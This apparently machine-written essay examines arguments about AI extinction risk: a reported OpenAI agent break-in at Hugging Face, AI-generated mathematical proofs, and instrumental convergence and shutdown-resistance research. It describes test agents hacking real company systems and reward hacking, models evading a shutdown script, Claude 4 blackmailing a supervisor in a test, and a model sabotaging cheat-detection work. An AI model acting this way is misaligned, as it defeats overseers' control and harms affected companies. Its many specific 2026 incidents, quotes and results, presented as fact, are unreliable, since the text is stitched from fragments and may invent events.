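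Hiltzik and Melanie Mitchell blame the people who ran the test. The Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson agrees. In *Don't be seduced by the language of AI*, she argues that words such as "rogue" and "conspiring" make it easy to forget that OpenAI did not use proper safeguards. Heidy Khlaaf, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, says in an interview published by the AI Now Institute that talk of autonomy or intent is convenient for OpenAI because it excuses the company and makes its models look extremely powerful.

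A post on the blog Lawyers, Guns & Money grants that OpenAI's negligence made the incident possible, but says that pointing this out misses why it is disturbing. The post argues that it is disturbing because researchers had long predicted that large numbers of agents might work together to get round the limits people set, and some now had done so. Ajeya Cotra, who studies the risk of AI takeover, wrote that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", according to Platformer. Her figure is an impression rather than a measurement, and it concerns takeover, which is different from extinction.

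Much of this disagreement comes from treating three questions as one: who or what caused the actions, who is to blame for them, and who could have stopped them in time.

### What caused the actions

OpenAI's staff chose the test, reduced the safeguards and trained the models. If they had done any of these differently, the break-in might not have happened. But what the models had learned was also a cause, since a different model in the same conditions might have stayed inside the test. Cybernetic Forests' *Models Don't Go Rogue* provides some evidence for this. OpenAI was testing two models in parallel, and about 95% of the agents involved in the break-in came from one of them. Unless OpenAI ran far more agents on that model, the difference must have come largely from the models.

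Newport argues that there was no "rogue" agent, because systems in this kind of test are built to get round restrictions and break into servers. He is right about the type of action, but the test was meant to measure skill on a set of practice problems, which didn't require a real company's systems. Obsolete's *OpenAI's Warning Shot Taught Us Something We Should Already Know* points out that the exact instructions matter. The break-in was an extreme reading of a careless order if they encouraged the agents to show whatever hacking they could do, and cheating if they didn't. Either way, no person picked Hugging Face as the target or chose the thousands of separate steps that followed.

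OpenAI's own explanation resembles the boat race. Axios reports that during one training run, agents increasingly learned to look for weaknesses in their surroundings when the tools they were supposed to use were missing or broken, and some received rewards after doing so. In one case, an agent that had to recreate a program found a way to reach the original, copied the answer and got the reward for success. OpenAI acknowledged that such rewards can reinforce the behaviour. People had set the rewards without meaning to teach it.

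None of this shows that the agents had a will. A boat can circle a lagoon for points that its designers never meant it to collect, and nobody thinks it rebelled. According to Olson, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel speculated about the frustration that the agents at OpenAI "felt", compared shutting them down to death and wrote that some had "sacrificed" themselves for the others. He relied heavily on the agents' written reasoning, which included phrases such as "gut says". But models learn from text by people who have feelings, so they would produce such phrases whether or not they felt anything.

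Patel replied that he saw no value in avoiding words like "intention" and "motivation" when the behaviour is hard to make sense of without them. He has a point about words that help predict behaviour. If the agents were looking for answers, we would expect them to try another route when one was blocked, and anyone can check whether they did. Saying that they felt frustrated adds no such prediction. Olson would also drop "wanted", because AI systems have no wants or needs. But she accepts OpenAI's explanation that the causes were reward hacking, extreme persistence on difficult tasks and unauthorised communication. That explanation does not involve emotions, but it does describe behaviour that OpenAI had not specified, so it counts against premise 1 even if we reject the story about a machine civilisation.

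Samuel told Wiener in 1960 that a machine is not a genie. Schneier on Security's *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* (2026), by contrast, compares modern models to genies because they do what people ask in ways people neither expect nor want. The two statements are compatible, since Samuel was denying that machines have magic or a will, and the blog post's comparison depends on neither. Its examples are King Midas, whose food turned to gold along with everything else he touched, and the enchanted broom that Soares used to explain literal obedience.

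### Who is to blame, and who could have stopped it

The sceptics are mostly right about blame, which is the easiest of the three questions. A company that lowers its safeguards, gets a warning and carries on is responsible for what follows. Harvard Gazette's *When AI goes rogue* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, attributed the breach to rogue agents, while Anthropic blamed human error for a similar incident. Neither explanation changes who has to answer for the damage, and Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI after beginning an investigation.

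But blaming people for negligence usually implies that they did not intend the harm, because causing it deliberately would be worse than negligence. So Khlaaf and Mitchell can be entirely right about OpenAI's responsibility even if no person decided on the break-in. Nor would this excuse the company, since it has more reason to contain its systems properly if they do things it has not specified.

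Whether people can stop the agents in time matters most for extinction, because nobody would be left to assign blame afterwards. People at OpenAI could have ended the test, and they considered doing so on 27 June. The company wrote in its report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In that sense the agents were controllable, and Khlaaf says that very basic engineering practices could have prevented the incident completely.

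To control a system, people need more than the power to stop it. They also have to notice what is happening, understand how serious it is, and act before the damage is done. The staff on call noticed and could have acted, but they misjudged how serious it was. Later, according to a news report cited in Shostack's *Lessons from the OpenAI/HuggingFace AI Security Incident*, OpenAI did not realise for a week that its agent had been hacking another company. Although people had caused the incident, they were not in control of it that week, because a working off switch is no help when nobody knows it is needed. This is the problem of speed that Wiener had described.

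The incident does not show that control was impossible, either. The early warnings came weeks before the company disclosed the break-in, and more cautious staff might have stopped the test at the first one. This is much better news than if the agents had defeated every precaution a careful company could take, but how reassuring it is depends on how often companies are careful. Axios reports that in the following weeks Anthropic and Meta said their models had also hacked real systems during tests. In September, according to the timeline in Millar (2026), *We Have Failed Our First Collective AI Safety Challenge*, Google announced that its Gemini models had hacked three companies' systems in May without Google's knowledge. If ordinary care is enough to prevent such incidents, four of the leading developers failed to take it within a few months of each other.

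## Whether machines produce anything that was not put in

In the argument from programming, the premise is that AI does only what people programmed it to do, and the conclusion is that AI has no autonomous or creative thought. Behaviour that nobody specified, such as the boat's circling, does not refute the conclusion, because a broken machine also does things nobody specified and we don't call it creative. Whether a machine can originate anything is a separate question, which people were asking a century before anyone built an electronic computer.

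### Lovelace's remark and Turing's answers

In the 1840s Ada Lovelace wrote that the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage had designed, had "no pretensions to originate anything" and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". The mathematician Alan Turing (1950) quoted her in an article about whether machines can think, and answered her in several ways that are easy to confuse.

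Turing agreed with the physicist Douglas Hartree that Lovelace was describing the Analytical Engine, not setting a limit for all machines. He added that the Engine was a universal computer, so with enough storage and speed, and the right program, it could imitate any other digital machine. If any digital machine could originate something, the Engine could have done so too.

Turing then considered a variant of the objection, that a machine can never take us by surprise. He wrote that machines surprised him all the time, mostly because he had not calculated carefully enough what they would do. He thought people who believe machines cannot surprise us assume that anyone who knows a fact immediately sees everything that follows from it. That assumption fails for chess, because nobody can see how to win just by reading the rules, even though they fit on a page.

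Surprise is a weak test of originality, though. Turing had put a small program on the Manchester computer that answered any sixteen-digit number with another, and he defied anyone to predict its replies by studying earlier ones. The replies would surprise anybody, but they are hardly creative. *What got lost in translation* calls it peculiar that Turing turned a remark about originating something into one about surprising him, and treats his later answer about learning machines as a different reply.

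In that answer Turing suggested building a simple "child machine" and teaching it, partly with rewards and punishments. The teacher would often be "very largely ignorant" of what was going on inside it, though able to predict its behaviour to some extent. Turing thought this made it strange to say that a machine can do only what we know how to order it to do. He also explained how a machine's rules can change if they already describe everything it will do. The permanent rules stay the same while learning changes lesser rules, which he compared to the Constitution of the United States. In a language model, the code that runs the network and adjusts the weights stays the same while learning changes the weights.

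Turing's description fits today's developers well. But a teacher's ignorance shows only that the pupil contains something the teacher did not knowingly put there, which might be a brilliant idea or a bad habit.

### What Samuel's program learned

Samuel attributed his checkers program's wins over him to memory, accuracy and speed rather than originality, and the way it learned gives his view some support. According to the IEEE Computer Society's *Arthur Lee Samuel*, the program replayed games from *Lee's Guide to Checkers*, which marked the good moves, and adjusted its criteria until it chose the experts' moves as often as possible.

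Suppose that the program scores a move by adding 4 points for each piece it gains to 1 point for each move it leaves open. Move A gains a piece and leaves two moves open, while move B gains nothing and leaves five open:

$$A = 4 \times 1 + 1 \times 2 = 6 \qquad B = 4 \times 0 + 1 \times 5 = 5$$

The program scores move A higher, but the expert in the book played B. If the program lowers the value of a piece from 4 to 2, A scores 4 and B still scores 5, so the program now chooses the expert's move. After thousands of such corrections (the numbers here are invented), the program has a value for the piece that Samuel never wrote down. He would say, correctly, that it came from the experts.

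In the early 1960s Arthur Samuel's checkers program beat the Connecticut state champion, who ranked fourth in the country. Its play drew only on Samuel's code, a book and its own practice games, but nobody had put the winning game into it. Whether that game was original depends on how we define "original".

### Three meanings of "creative"

An idea can be new to the person who has it. A child who notices that 1 + 3 = 4 and 1 + 3 + 5 = 9, and works out that adding up consecutive odd numbers from 1 always gives a square, has had a creative idea even though mathematicians have known this since antiquity.

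An idea can also be new to the world, which means that nobody has had it before. A random string of letters is usually new in this sense too, so the idea must also be worth having, for example because it solves a problem that people have tried and failed to solve.

People sometimes call work creative because it arises from the maker's own purposes. A poet who writes about a dead friend chose the subject because it mattered to her. A student who writes equally good verse because a teacher assigned it is not being creative in this sense.

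Learning from human writing does not stop a machine's ideas from being original, any more than a university education stops a mathematician's. Turing argued that nobody can be certain their own original work did not grow from a seed planted by teaching.

### The Unique Games proof

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released results on 372 open problems in mathematics and related fields. One was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, an idea about why some problems are hard for computers. It concerns systems of equations like this one, where each unknown is a whole number from 0 to 6 and the arithmetic goes back to 0 after 6, like a clock with seven hours:

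$$x_1 = 2x_2 \qquad x_2 = 3x_3 \qquad x_3 = 6x_1 + 1$$

Each equation links two unknowns, and choosing either one fixes the other, which is why the problem is called "unique". If $x_3$ is 1, then $x_2$ must be 3 and $x_1$ must be 6. The last equation then makes $x_3$ equal to 37, which is 2 on the seven-hour clock and contradicts the starting value. The other six starting values fail in the same way, so at most two of the three equations can hold together.

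When a large system has a perfect solution, a computer can find it quickly by trying every value for one unknown and following the links. The problem gets hard when some of the equations must fail, because nobody knows which ones. The conjecture is that, if the unknowns can take enough different values, it is NP-hard to tell systems in which 99% of the equations can hold at once from systems in which no more than 1% can. A problem is NP-hard if a fast general method for it would also give fast methods for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Discopal's *Unique games conjecture* gives the formal statement, in which the two percentages can be as close to 100 and 0 as anyone likes.

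In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) explains that the conjecture matters because it implies that, for many optimisation problems, it is NP-hard to find an approximate answer even slightly better than the one a standard technique gives. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had been working towards a proof for as long as he had known her. He published the text messages she sent him on the night of the release.

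Moshkovitz wrote that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code". In this kind of proof, a code is a way of writing each possible answer as a much longer string, so that checking a few places is enough to catch a bad one. She did not recognise the code as either the long code or the short code, which specialists already knew, and called the construction "some alien craziness". She was also scathing about the writing, saying it was impossible to read without AI help and full of irrelevant citations. She thought there might be a more natural proof that used a different code.

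This was a first impression, and Aaronson said that humans had apparently understood almost none of the released proofs so far. Lean, a program that checks every logical step, accepted this proof, but it cannot check whether an idea is new, so we depend on specialists for that. Moshkovitz was well placed to recognise a borrowed construction, and after years of work on the problem she had no obvious reason to exaggerate what the machine had done.

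The best human experts had also been getting closer, but they had not reached the full conjecture. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) reports that Dor Minzer, an MIT professor, heard rumours on 11 September that OpenAI had a proof. Three days later, he and two doctoral students posted a 95-page paper. A Chinese news report, Huxiu's *7年心血恐被AI抢先* (2026), says that Minzer had spent seven years on related questions and that his team proved a weaker statement than OpenAI's.

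Samuel argued that a machine can do nothing until someone has shown it how. People had taught OpenAI's model a great deal of mathematics, but nobody could have shown it how to prove this conjecture, because nobody knew of a proof before the model produced one.

It is harder to tell how much help the model got. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) point out that OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of its results. A prompt might have contained a useful hint, but it can't have contained a proof that nobody had. They also report that each result took an average of about three hours of ordinary computing, and that the model tried about 4,000 problems, which means it made progress on roughly 9% of them.

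### Other results from 2026

Some of the year's results were less inventive. In May an OpenAI model found a counterexample to a 1946 conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* reports that the tools were familiar but nobody seemed to have used them on this problem. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, said the model had not invented anything fundamentally new and had "just executed like an amazing mathematician". The mathematician Melanie Matchett Wood thought people had probably made little progress because they believed the conjecture was true. The model may therefore have succeeded partly because it searched for a counterexample when experts saw no reason to. Human mathematicians substantially improved the result within weeks, according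 to Quanta Magazine.

The Navier–Stokes result is less useful as evidence of originality, because people disagree about where its method came from. OpenAI announced that its system had solved the problem in 88 hours. Mukunda (2026) notes in *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence* that only three years earlier, the company was saying that its models were good at grade-school mathematics. Live Science reported in September that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster accuses OpenAI of taking up the method after hearing about his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work, and denies that the prompts Buckmaster had typed into its coding tool could have influenced the model. The proof is equally valid either way, but if Buckmaster is right, people supplied the central idea and the machines carried it out, whereas on OpenAI's account the machines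 did both.

In November Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the pattern of the prime numbers. The proof is 17.4 million lines of Lean code. Aaronson reported it on his blog under the heading *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026). He used "stochastic parrots", a dismissive name for language models coined in 2021, ironically.

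On 2 December Anthropic published a five-page answer to the invariant subspace problem, as the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras reported that month. When a globe spins, the points on its axis stay on the axis. Mathematicians had asked for decades whether every well-behaved transformation of a certain infinite-dimensional space must similarly keep some smaller part of the space within itself. One of Anthropic's internal models built a transformation for which no such part exists.

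### The forecast that reasoning would not come

The proofs of 2026 are about as complex as reasoning gets, contrary to the University of Bath's 2024 forecast for larger language models. The forecast may have failed because it was about making models larger, whereas developers also trained them with rewards on problems with checkable answers. That explanation doesn't support the conclusion that such systems pose no threat, because people were always free to change the training.

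Models can learn mathematics from centuries of written proofs, so the defender might also call it a special case. That reply is harder to make about ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar surroundings. The test places an AI system in a series of simple game-like environments without explaining the rules or the aim, and the system must work out both by trial and error. When the organisation ARC Prize launched the test in March 2026, people could solve every environment and the leading models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one that people had adapted for OpenAI's models.

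The thirty-point gap between those two scores shows that what people build around a model still matters a lot. But even the lower score counts against the Bath view that models need explicit instructions for anything beyond the most obvious tasks. In such a game, a model works out things that are new to it but already known to the game's designers.

### Tasks that nobody can check automatically

The best current reply from sceptics is that these successes are real but came on tasks with easily checked answers. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on such tasks and on open-ended ones. Lean can check a proof and a game produces a score, but no existing program can check whether a research question is worth asking.

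Turing's article contains a small example of why checking helps. To find a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits, you can try numbers in order or at random until you reach 81, since 8 + 1 = 9 and 9 × 9 = 81. This takes no insight, only a way to recognise the answer. Nobody could find the Unique Games proof by trying random strings of symbols, because there are far too many, so the model had to produce promising candidates. Still, a reliable check lets developers reward success in training and discard failures afterwards.

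In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested what happens without such a check. They gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the central question from each of two unpublished AI research papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use to write a paper on each. The researchers who wrote the original papers graded the results as conference submissions and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

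The two agents did all the engineering without help and began with ideas much like the human authors'. They dropped their most ambitious ideas after testing them on small amounts of data. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. When automated reviews found serious faults, the agents mostly added caveats instead of rethinking the work. Both finished with more than half their budget unused.

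Kirgis and colleagues describe some of this as uncreative, but they disagree among themselves about whether the agents lacked creativity, lacked judgement or got stuck. One agent's highest mark, 3 out of 4, was for originality. The experiment covered only two papers, and the graders knew that an AI had written the work. They had also already answered the same questions in their own way. More capable models have come out since. But an experiment with a second company's model produced nearly all the same failures, and more recent evidence is similar. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises a November report in MIT Technology Review on tests by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its researchers considered none of the designs useful.

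Melanie Mitchell, the Santa Fe Institute researcher who objects to talk of "rogue agents", argues more broadly in *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review, June 2026) that AI systems do brilliantly on some problems and fail on others that look much the same, whereas a person who is good at one kind of problem is usually good at similar ones. She cites a study by Apple researchers in which irrelevant details made several models do much worse. In one problem, someone picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, when five are a bit small. The answer is 190, because small kiwis still count.

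The kiwi result is from 2025 and the essay came out before the autumn's proofs, so the best models may no longer fail on some of Mitchell's examples. The later evidence still fits uneven ability quite well, since a proof of the Riemann hypothesis and a batch of useless evaluations came in the same year. Her most important claim for the argument from programming is about motivation rather than ability. She writes that people are curious and care about what their actions lead to, while a language model has "no self-generated desires or motivations".

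The mathematics does not contradict her. Khot proposed the Unique Games Conjecture, and OpenAI's staff chose the problems and started the model. No one has reported that a model took up the conjecture because it found the question interesting. Premise 2, that AI has no autonomous or creative thought, is therefore false if "creative" means producing something new to the machine or to the world, but it may well be true if "creative" means working from purposes of one's own.

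### How much creativity a catastrophe would need

A defender who relies on that last meaning must also use it in premise 3, that nothing without autonomous or creative thought can threaten humanity with extinction. The premise then means that a machine must have its own purposes to be that dangerous. But a murderer can give a machine its purpose, and so can a badly chosen score, as with Wiener's war machine.

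The means may not need much creativity either, since someone could copy a known weapon. Getting past defenders who have prepared for every known attack might take an idea that is new to the world, and the proofs suggest that machines can sometimes produce such ideas. So a catastrophe might require no creativity or a good deal of it, depending on how it happens. But the machine would need purposes of its own only if neither people nor training had supplied any.

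Treating the proofs as a sign of danger would be just as wrong. A model that invents a strange code has shown that it can find something that passes a test, but not that it wants anything or would resist being switched off. Mathematics is also an unusually easy place to act, because nobody tries to stop a proof, it needs no materials, and a failed attempt uses only a little computing time. A plan to harm people would run into opponents and accidents, and would require the kind of judgement that the agents in Kirgis's experiment lacked.

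That is some comfort, but less than it seems, because harmful tasks can be checkable too. An attacker can't use a program to check whether a new virus will spread among people as intended. Hacking, however, is more like proving a theorem than writing a good research paper, because an agent can find out within seconds whether it has broken into a computer system.

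## Whether pursuing an assigned goal leads to seeking power

Even if a language model has no desires of its own, it could end up seeking power because power helps with a task somebody gave it. Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot sent to fetch coffee. Even if the robot doesn't fear death, it has a reason to avoid being switched off, because then it couldn't fetch the coffee.

In 2008, Stephen Omohundro made this argument about AI systems in general. Nick Bostrom developed it into what he called instrumental convergence, the claim that many goals give a reason to seek the same means. The philosopher Gallow writes in *Instrumental Divergence* that both men expected a superintelligent machine to try to survive, keep its present desires, improve itself and acquire resources, even if we knew nothing about what it ultimately wanted.

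A machine cannot work on its task while it is off, so it has a reason to avoid being turned off. Money, energy, computing power and better planning help with almost any task. The reason to keep a goal is less obvious. Suppose people try to change a machine's goal from making as many paperclips as possible to making as few as possible. If they succeed, there will probably be fewer paperclips, which is bad by the standard of the machine's current goal. So it has a reason to prevent the change.

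This argument does not require anyone to build in a drive for survival, so the fact that machines never went through natural selection does not refute it. Samuel used the phrase "subsidiary intentions" for aims that follow from the programmer's own. Omohundro and Bostrom in effect predict that almost any sufficiently capable machine will have subsidiary intentions to stay switched on and gain resources.

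### A theorem about keeping options open

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) examines mathematically whether this reasoning just treats machines as if they were people, as LeCun and Pinker had suggested. It mentions Marvin Minsky's old example of a machine that, assigned to prove the Riemann hypothesis, turns the planet and everyone on it into computing equipment.

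In their model, a state is a complete situation the agent could be in, and an action moves the agent from one state to another. A reward function gives each state a number for how good it is. A policy specifies an action for every state, and an optimal policy yields the most reward possible over time.

Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. To measure it in some state $s$, they work out how well the agent could do from there under each of many reward functions, and take the average:

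$$\text{power}(s) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma} \times \text{average of } \big[V^*(s) - R(s)\big]$$

Here $V^*(s)$ is the total reward that an optimal policy would collect starting from $s$, and $R(s)$ is the reward for being in $s$. The formula subtracts $R(s)$ because the agent can no longer affect it. The number $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count compared with earlier ones. The fraction in front stops the total from growing without limit as $\gamma$ gets close to 1.

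A small case shows where the result comes from. Suppose that a machine can let people switch it off, which leads to one final state, or stay on, which lets it choose later among three others. It cares only about where it ends up. We don't know its goal, so we draw the values of the four final states independently from the same continuous distribution. Ties then have zero probability, and each state has the same chance of being the best. Three of the four lie behind staying on, so:

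$$P(\text{staying on leads to the best state}) = \frac{3}{4}$$

If staying on led to $n$ final states instead of three, the probability would be $n/(n+1)$. With 99 states it would be 99%.

By this measure, the machine also has more power when it stays on, because it can pick the best of several states instead of taking the only one left. If the values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a single state is worth 1/2 on average, while the best of three is worth 3/4.

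The theorem does not depend on drawing values at random. Any four different values, such as 1, 2, 3 and 4, can be assigned to the four final states in 24 orders. The highest value lands on the switched-off state in six of them and on one of the other three states in the remaining 18, which is again three-quarters. In this sense "most" reward functions favour staying on. Turner and colleagues apply the same idea to the video game Pac-Man, where being caught by a ghost leads to a single "game over" state. Most reward functions favour avoiding the ghosts, including ones unrelated to the game's usual score.

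They conclude that agents of this kind would generally stop people from deactivating them if they physically could. They also conjecture, but do not prove, that such agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. The theorem does not imply that gaining power is always the best choice. In one of their examples, an agent that takes a detour can still reach three final states, while an agent that takes a more direct route can reach only two of them. The detour gives more power, but the direct route is best two-thirds of the time.

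### Whether the theorem applies to trained systems

Alexander Turner and colleagues warn that trained systems are rarely optimal, and that their results do not prove that a superintelligent AI would seek power. Turner has since gone further, saying that the paper makes a serious mistake by treating reward as a trained system's goal, when training uses reward only to adjust the system's weights.

Researchers tried to bring the theorem closer to real systems in two later papers. Turner and Tadepalli, in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, dropped the requirement that the agent be optimal. They showed that the tendency also appears in many agents that choose less well, provided that changing the agent's goal can redirect its choices. Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar studied trained agents in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023).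 They assume that training settles what an agent values only in the situations it met during training, and that in a new situation every set of values that fits the training is equally likely. Swapping two values in any set that favours shutting down gives a set that favours staying on. When there are several ways of staying on, there are several such swaps, so more sets favour staying on than shutting down.

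The philosopher Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, thinks the assumption of equal likelihood is badly wrong. Suppose you see an albino snake for the first time, and it is somebody's unattended pet. You could walk away, steal it, kill it or use it to frighten children. Three of these four options are bad, but you aren't 75% likely to choose one of them, because you already know that stealing and cruelty are wrong. Language models also learn general ideas such as theft, so a model that wouldn't steal a garden snake probably wouldn't steal an albino one.

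This is a good reason to reject the assumption of equal likelihood, but training does not carry over to new situations as reliably as the snake example suggests. Betley's team trained a model on flawed code, and it then gave malicious advice about other subjects. Anthropic's safety training on conversations did not carry over well to work as an agent. People have to test a trained model to find out how it will respond to a shutdown request in a new situation, because they can't learn this by counting the possible goals.

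Counting has another weakness. In a companion paper, *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) imagines replacing the single switched-off state with "Dreamland", a large group of states that the agent can move between but never leave. In each of them it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If we put ten such states into the small case above, ten of the thirteen final states are in Dreamland. The probability that the best one is there is $10/13$, or about 77%, so the agent now "tends" to choose Dreamland over staying on. A sensible agent would see that the ten states are nearly the same and value them alike. But then we can't learn much about its choices by counting states, including the three it can reach by staying on.

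Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends the idea without counting. Suppose a machine that stays on could do nothing, with the same results as if it were off. Then staying on gives it every option that being off does, plus others. Whatever the machine's goal, its best option while on is at least as good as its best option while off. Adding an option to being off, such as counting sheep, makes no difference if the machine could also do that while on.

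Tarsney admits that this takes some idealisation. Being off and doing nothing while on don't always have the same results, especially if somebody has just asked the machine to shut down. An agent that gives weight to what people ask would count ignoring the request as a worse result, even if it then did nothing. In most real choices, each option also closes off something that another leaves open, so neither option's list of possible results contains the other's. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank all the options an agent might face unless we know something about its goals. He thinks the idea is more predictive when an agent has a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power, because that option would include almost all the others. The idea is therefore more informative about the kind of agent that worries Bostrom than about the agents people use now.

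### How strong the pull is

Something can be useful to have but not worth the trouble of getting. Gallow points out that a billion dollars would help him achieve his ends, but he won't try to become a billionaire, because of the time it would take and the risk of failure. He thinks Bostrom moves too quickly from claiming that power would be useful to a machine to claiming that the machine will pursue it.

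To test the second claim, Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, draws her desires at random, and asks which choices those desires would make rational. He finds that Sia tends to prefer choices that leave less to chance, preserve her desires, and give her more options later. He finds no general bias towards survival, self-improvement, new technology or resources.

This is consistent with the 3/4 in the small case, because that figure came from the three later options and not from survival itself. If staying on led to only one final state, the formula would give 1/2, which means no bias. Survival does often keep options open, but the link between keeping options open and getting rid of people is much weaker. Thorstad reports Gallow's argument that disempowering humanity might even reduce an agent's options, by leaving it fewer others to interact with.

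*The Veto Variable* (2026) replies to Gallow without drawing goals at random. It treats people's ability to overrule an agent as a disadvantage to the agent whatever its goal, and concludes from premises about persistence that agents have an incentive to seek power, as Bostrom expected. But it concedes that the strength of this incentive is an open question, and a weak incentive may have no effect on what an agent does.

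Gallow's example is a machine whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. Hoarding resources would just delay the milk. To use invented numbers, suppose the machine scores 100 points for delivering the milk, minus 1 for every minute it takes, and there is a 1% chance that someone will switch it off on the way. Removing that risk is worth at most about 1 point. If removing it takes ten minutes, the machine loses 10 points, so it should just get the milk. Now suppose instead that the machine scores 1 point for every minute it keeps a factory running, with no end date. Ten minutes is then a trivial loss compared with a 1% risk of losing everything that comes after.

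The same machine could therefore have a strong reason to resist shutdown in one job and no reason in another. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* likewise makes exceptions for goals that are easy to satisfy and for goals that concern only the near future. Such limits help only if they are part of what the machine actually pursues. Soares's broom, for example, kept fetching water even though it had only one cauldron to fill.

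Real agents may also care about more than one thing. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* objects that accounts of convergence assume a machine with a single overriding goal, whereas people have many, and language models learn from texts that express a great variety of human values. Thorstad similarly says that money would help with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. He argues that convergence leads to catastrophe only if machines would pursue power *to the point of* permanently disempowering humanity. This is a much stronger claim than that they would find some power useful, as nearly everyone does.

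Thorstad offers some evidence that language models weigh considerations other than their assigned goal. He asked GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. He then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research, as in one of Russell's examples. It refused, saying that this would cause unnecessary harm. But this was a conversation, and models have behaved worse as agents than in conversation. GPT-4o is also the model that Betley's team retrained on flawed code.

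Training can also turn a means into an end. Thorstad describes an agent that learned to open chests with keys in a simple game. When researchers put it somewhere with plenty of keys, it collected keys and ignored the chests. Similarly, an agent that was always rewarded after gaining money or access could, in principle, come to pursue those for their own sake. Thorstad replies that such examples come from very simple systems, and that any current language model can explain why hoarding keys is a mistake. That is true, but a model that can explain a mistake might still make it.

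Whether an agent has reason to protect its goal is also disputed. Gallow's calculations support the idea that it does, but Southan, Ward and Semler argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that being rational about means does not require an agent to preserve its goals. Their argument has some merit, since someone who gives up the goal of running a marathon makes no mistake by skipping training afterwards. But it would show only that a machine can let people change its goal without being irrational, not that it will, so it is less reassuring than a test would be.

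### Tests of whether models accept shutdown

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues ran what Thorstad considers the most comprehensive test of this kind. They gave thirteen leading models a series of maths problems. Partway through, they told each model that asking for the next problem would trigger a script that shut it down. They counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted 88% to 95% of the time.

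The models had a task to finish and nobody had told them to allow the shutdown, so these rates are less alarming than they look. When the researchers added an instruction to allow it, resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but Grok 4 still resisted 72% of the time. Telling Grok 4 more clearly to allow the shutdown even if this interrupted its task lowered its rate only to 67%. Adding that this instruction took priority over all others lowered the rate to 2%.

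A team at Google DeepMind suspected that the models had misunderstood. When it told three leading models that they could let the shutdown happen by continuing to ask for problems, they stopped resisting completely. They also stopped when the team told them they were being shut down so that a more capable system could replace them. This is hard to explain by a drive for survival, since a machine that cared about its own existence should have resisted more after hearing that. It fits better with models that were trying to finish an assigned task and had received conflicting instructions.

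That is good news about these models' motives, but instrumental convergence does not depend on a drive for survival. Its defenders predicted that a machine would avoid shutdown for the sake of its task, and in the first version of the test the three models did so most of the time. The later versions show that a clear instruction usually outweighs the task. Thorstad adds that nothing harmful was at stake in the maths problems, that this was one study of one task, and that most of the trouble came from a single model. The models also date from 2025, so we can't infer much about the models of late 2026 from either the high rates or the low ones.

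In another well-known test, Aengus Lynch and colleagues gave Claude 4 invented emails revealing that a supervisor planned to shut it down and that he was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. Critics can fairly call this contrived, since the emails supplied both the threat of shutdown and the means of blackmail. Such a test can show that a model is capable of this behaviour, but not how often it would happen in ordinary use. Kutasov's team found, using similar dilemmas, that the rate also depends on training.

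None of these rates measures whether a model would disobey instructions in order to stop its goal from being changed. Closer evidence comes from the Anthropic model that had learned to cheat. It sometimes sabotaged work on detecting cheating, which would have helped the cheating continue. But we can't tell from the sabotage whether the model was protecting a goal or had simply become untrustworthy in general.

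The Hugging Face break-in is the clearest case outside deliberate tests of shutdown or blackmail. Access to computers is a kind of power, and the agents sought it for an assigned test, although nobody had given them a desire for it. This was still far from an attempt to control people.

### Whether a request to stop changes the calculation

The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proved a theorem about agents that can affect whether someone presses their shutdown button. Under six assumptions, an agent that prefers what it expects to happen if it stays on will try to prevent the button from being pressed, and one that prefers what it expects after shutdown will try to get it pressed. Only an agent indifferent between the two would leave the button alone. This makes a safe agent seem very hard to design.

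Thorstad replies with a story about his dog. The dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but when told to drop it, he does. His preference changes once there is an order. A request can change a machine's calculation in a similar way, because it carries information. Suppose that a machine expects to do 10 points' worth of good by carrying on, but would lose 1,000 points if its work caused a disaster. Being off is worth 0. If it puts the chance of disaster at 0.1%, carrying on looks worthwhile:

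$$0.999 \times 10 - 0.001 \times 1000 \approx 9$$

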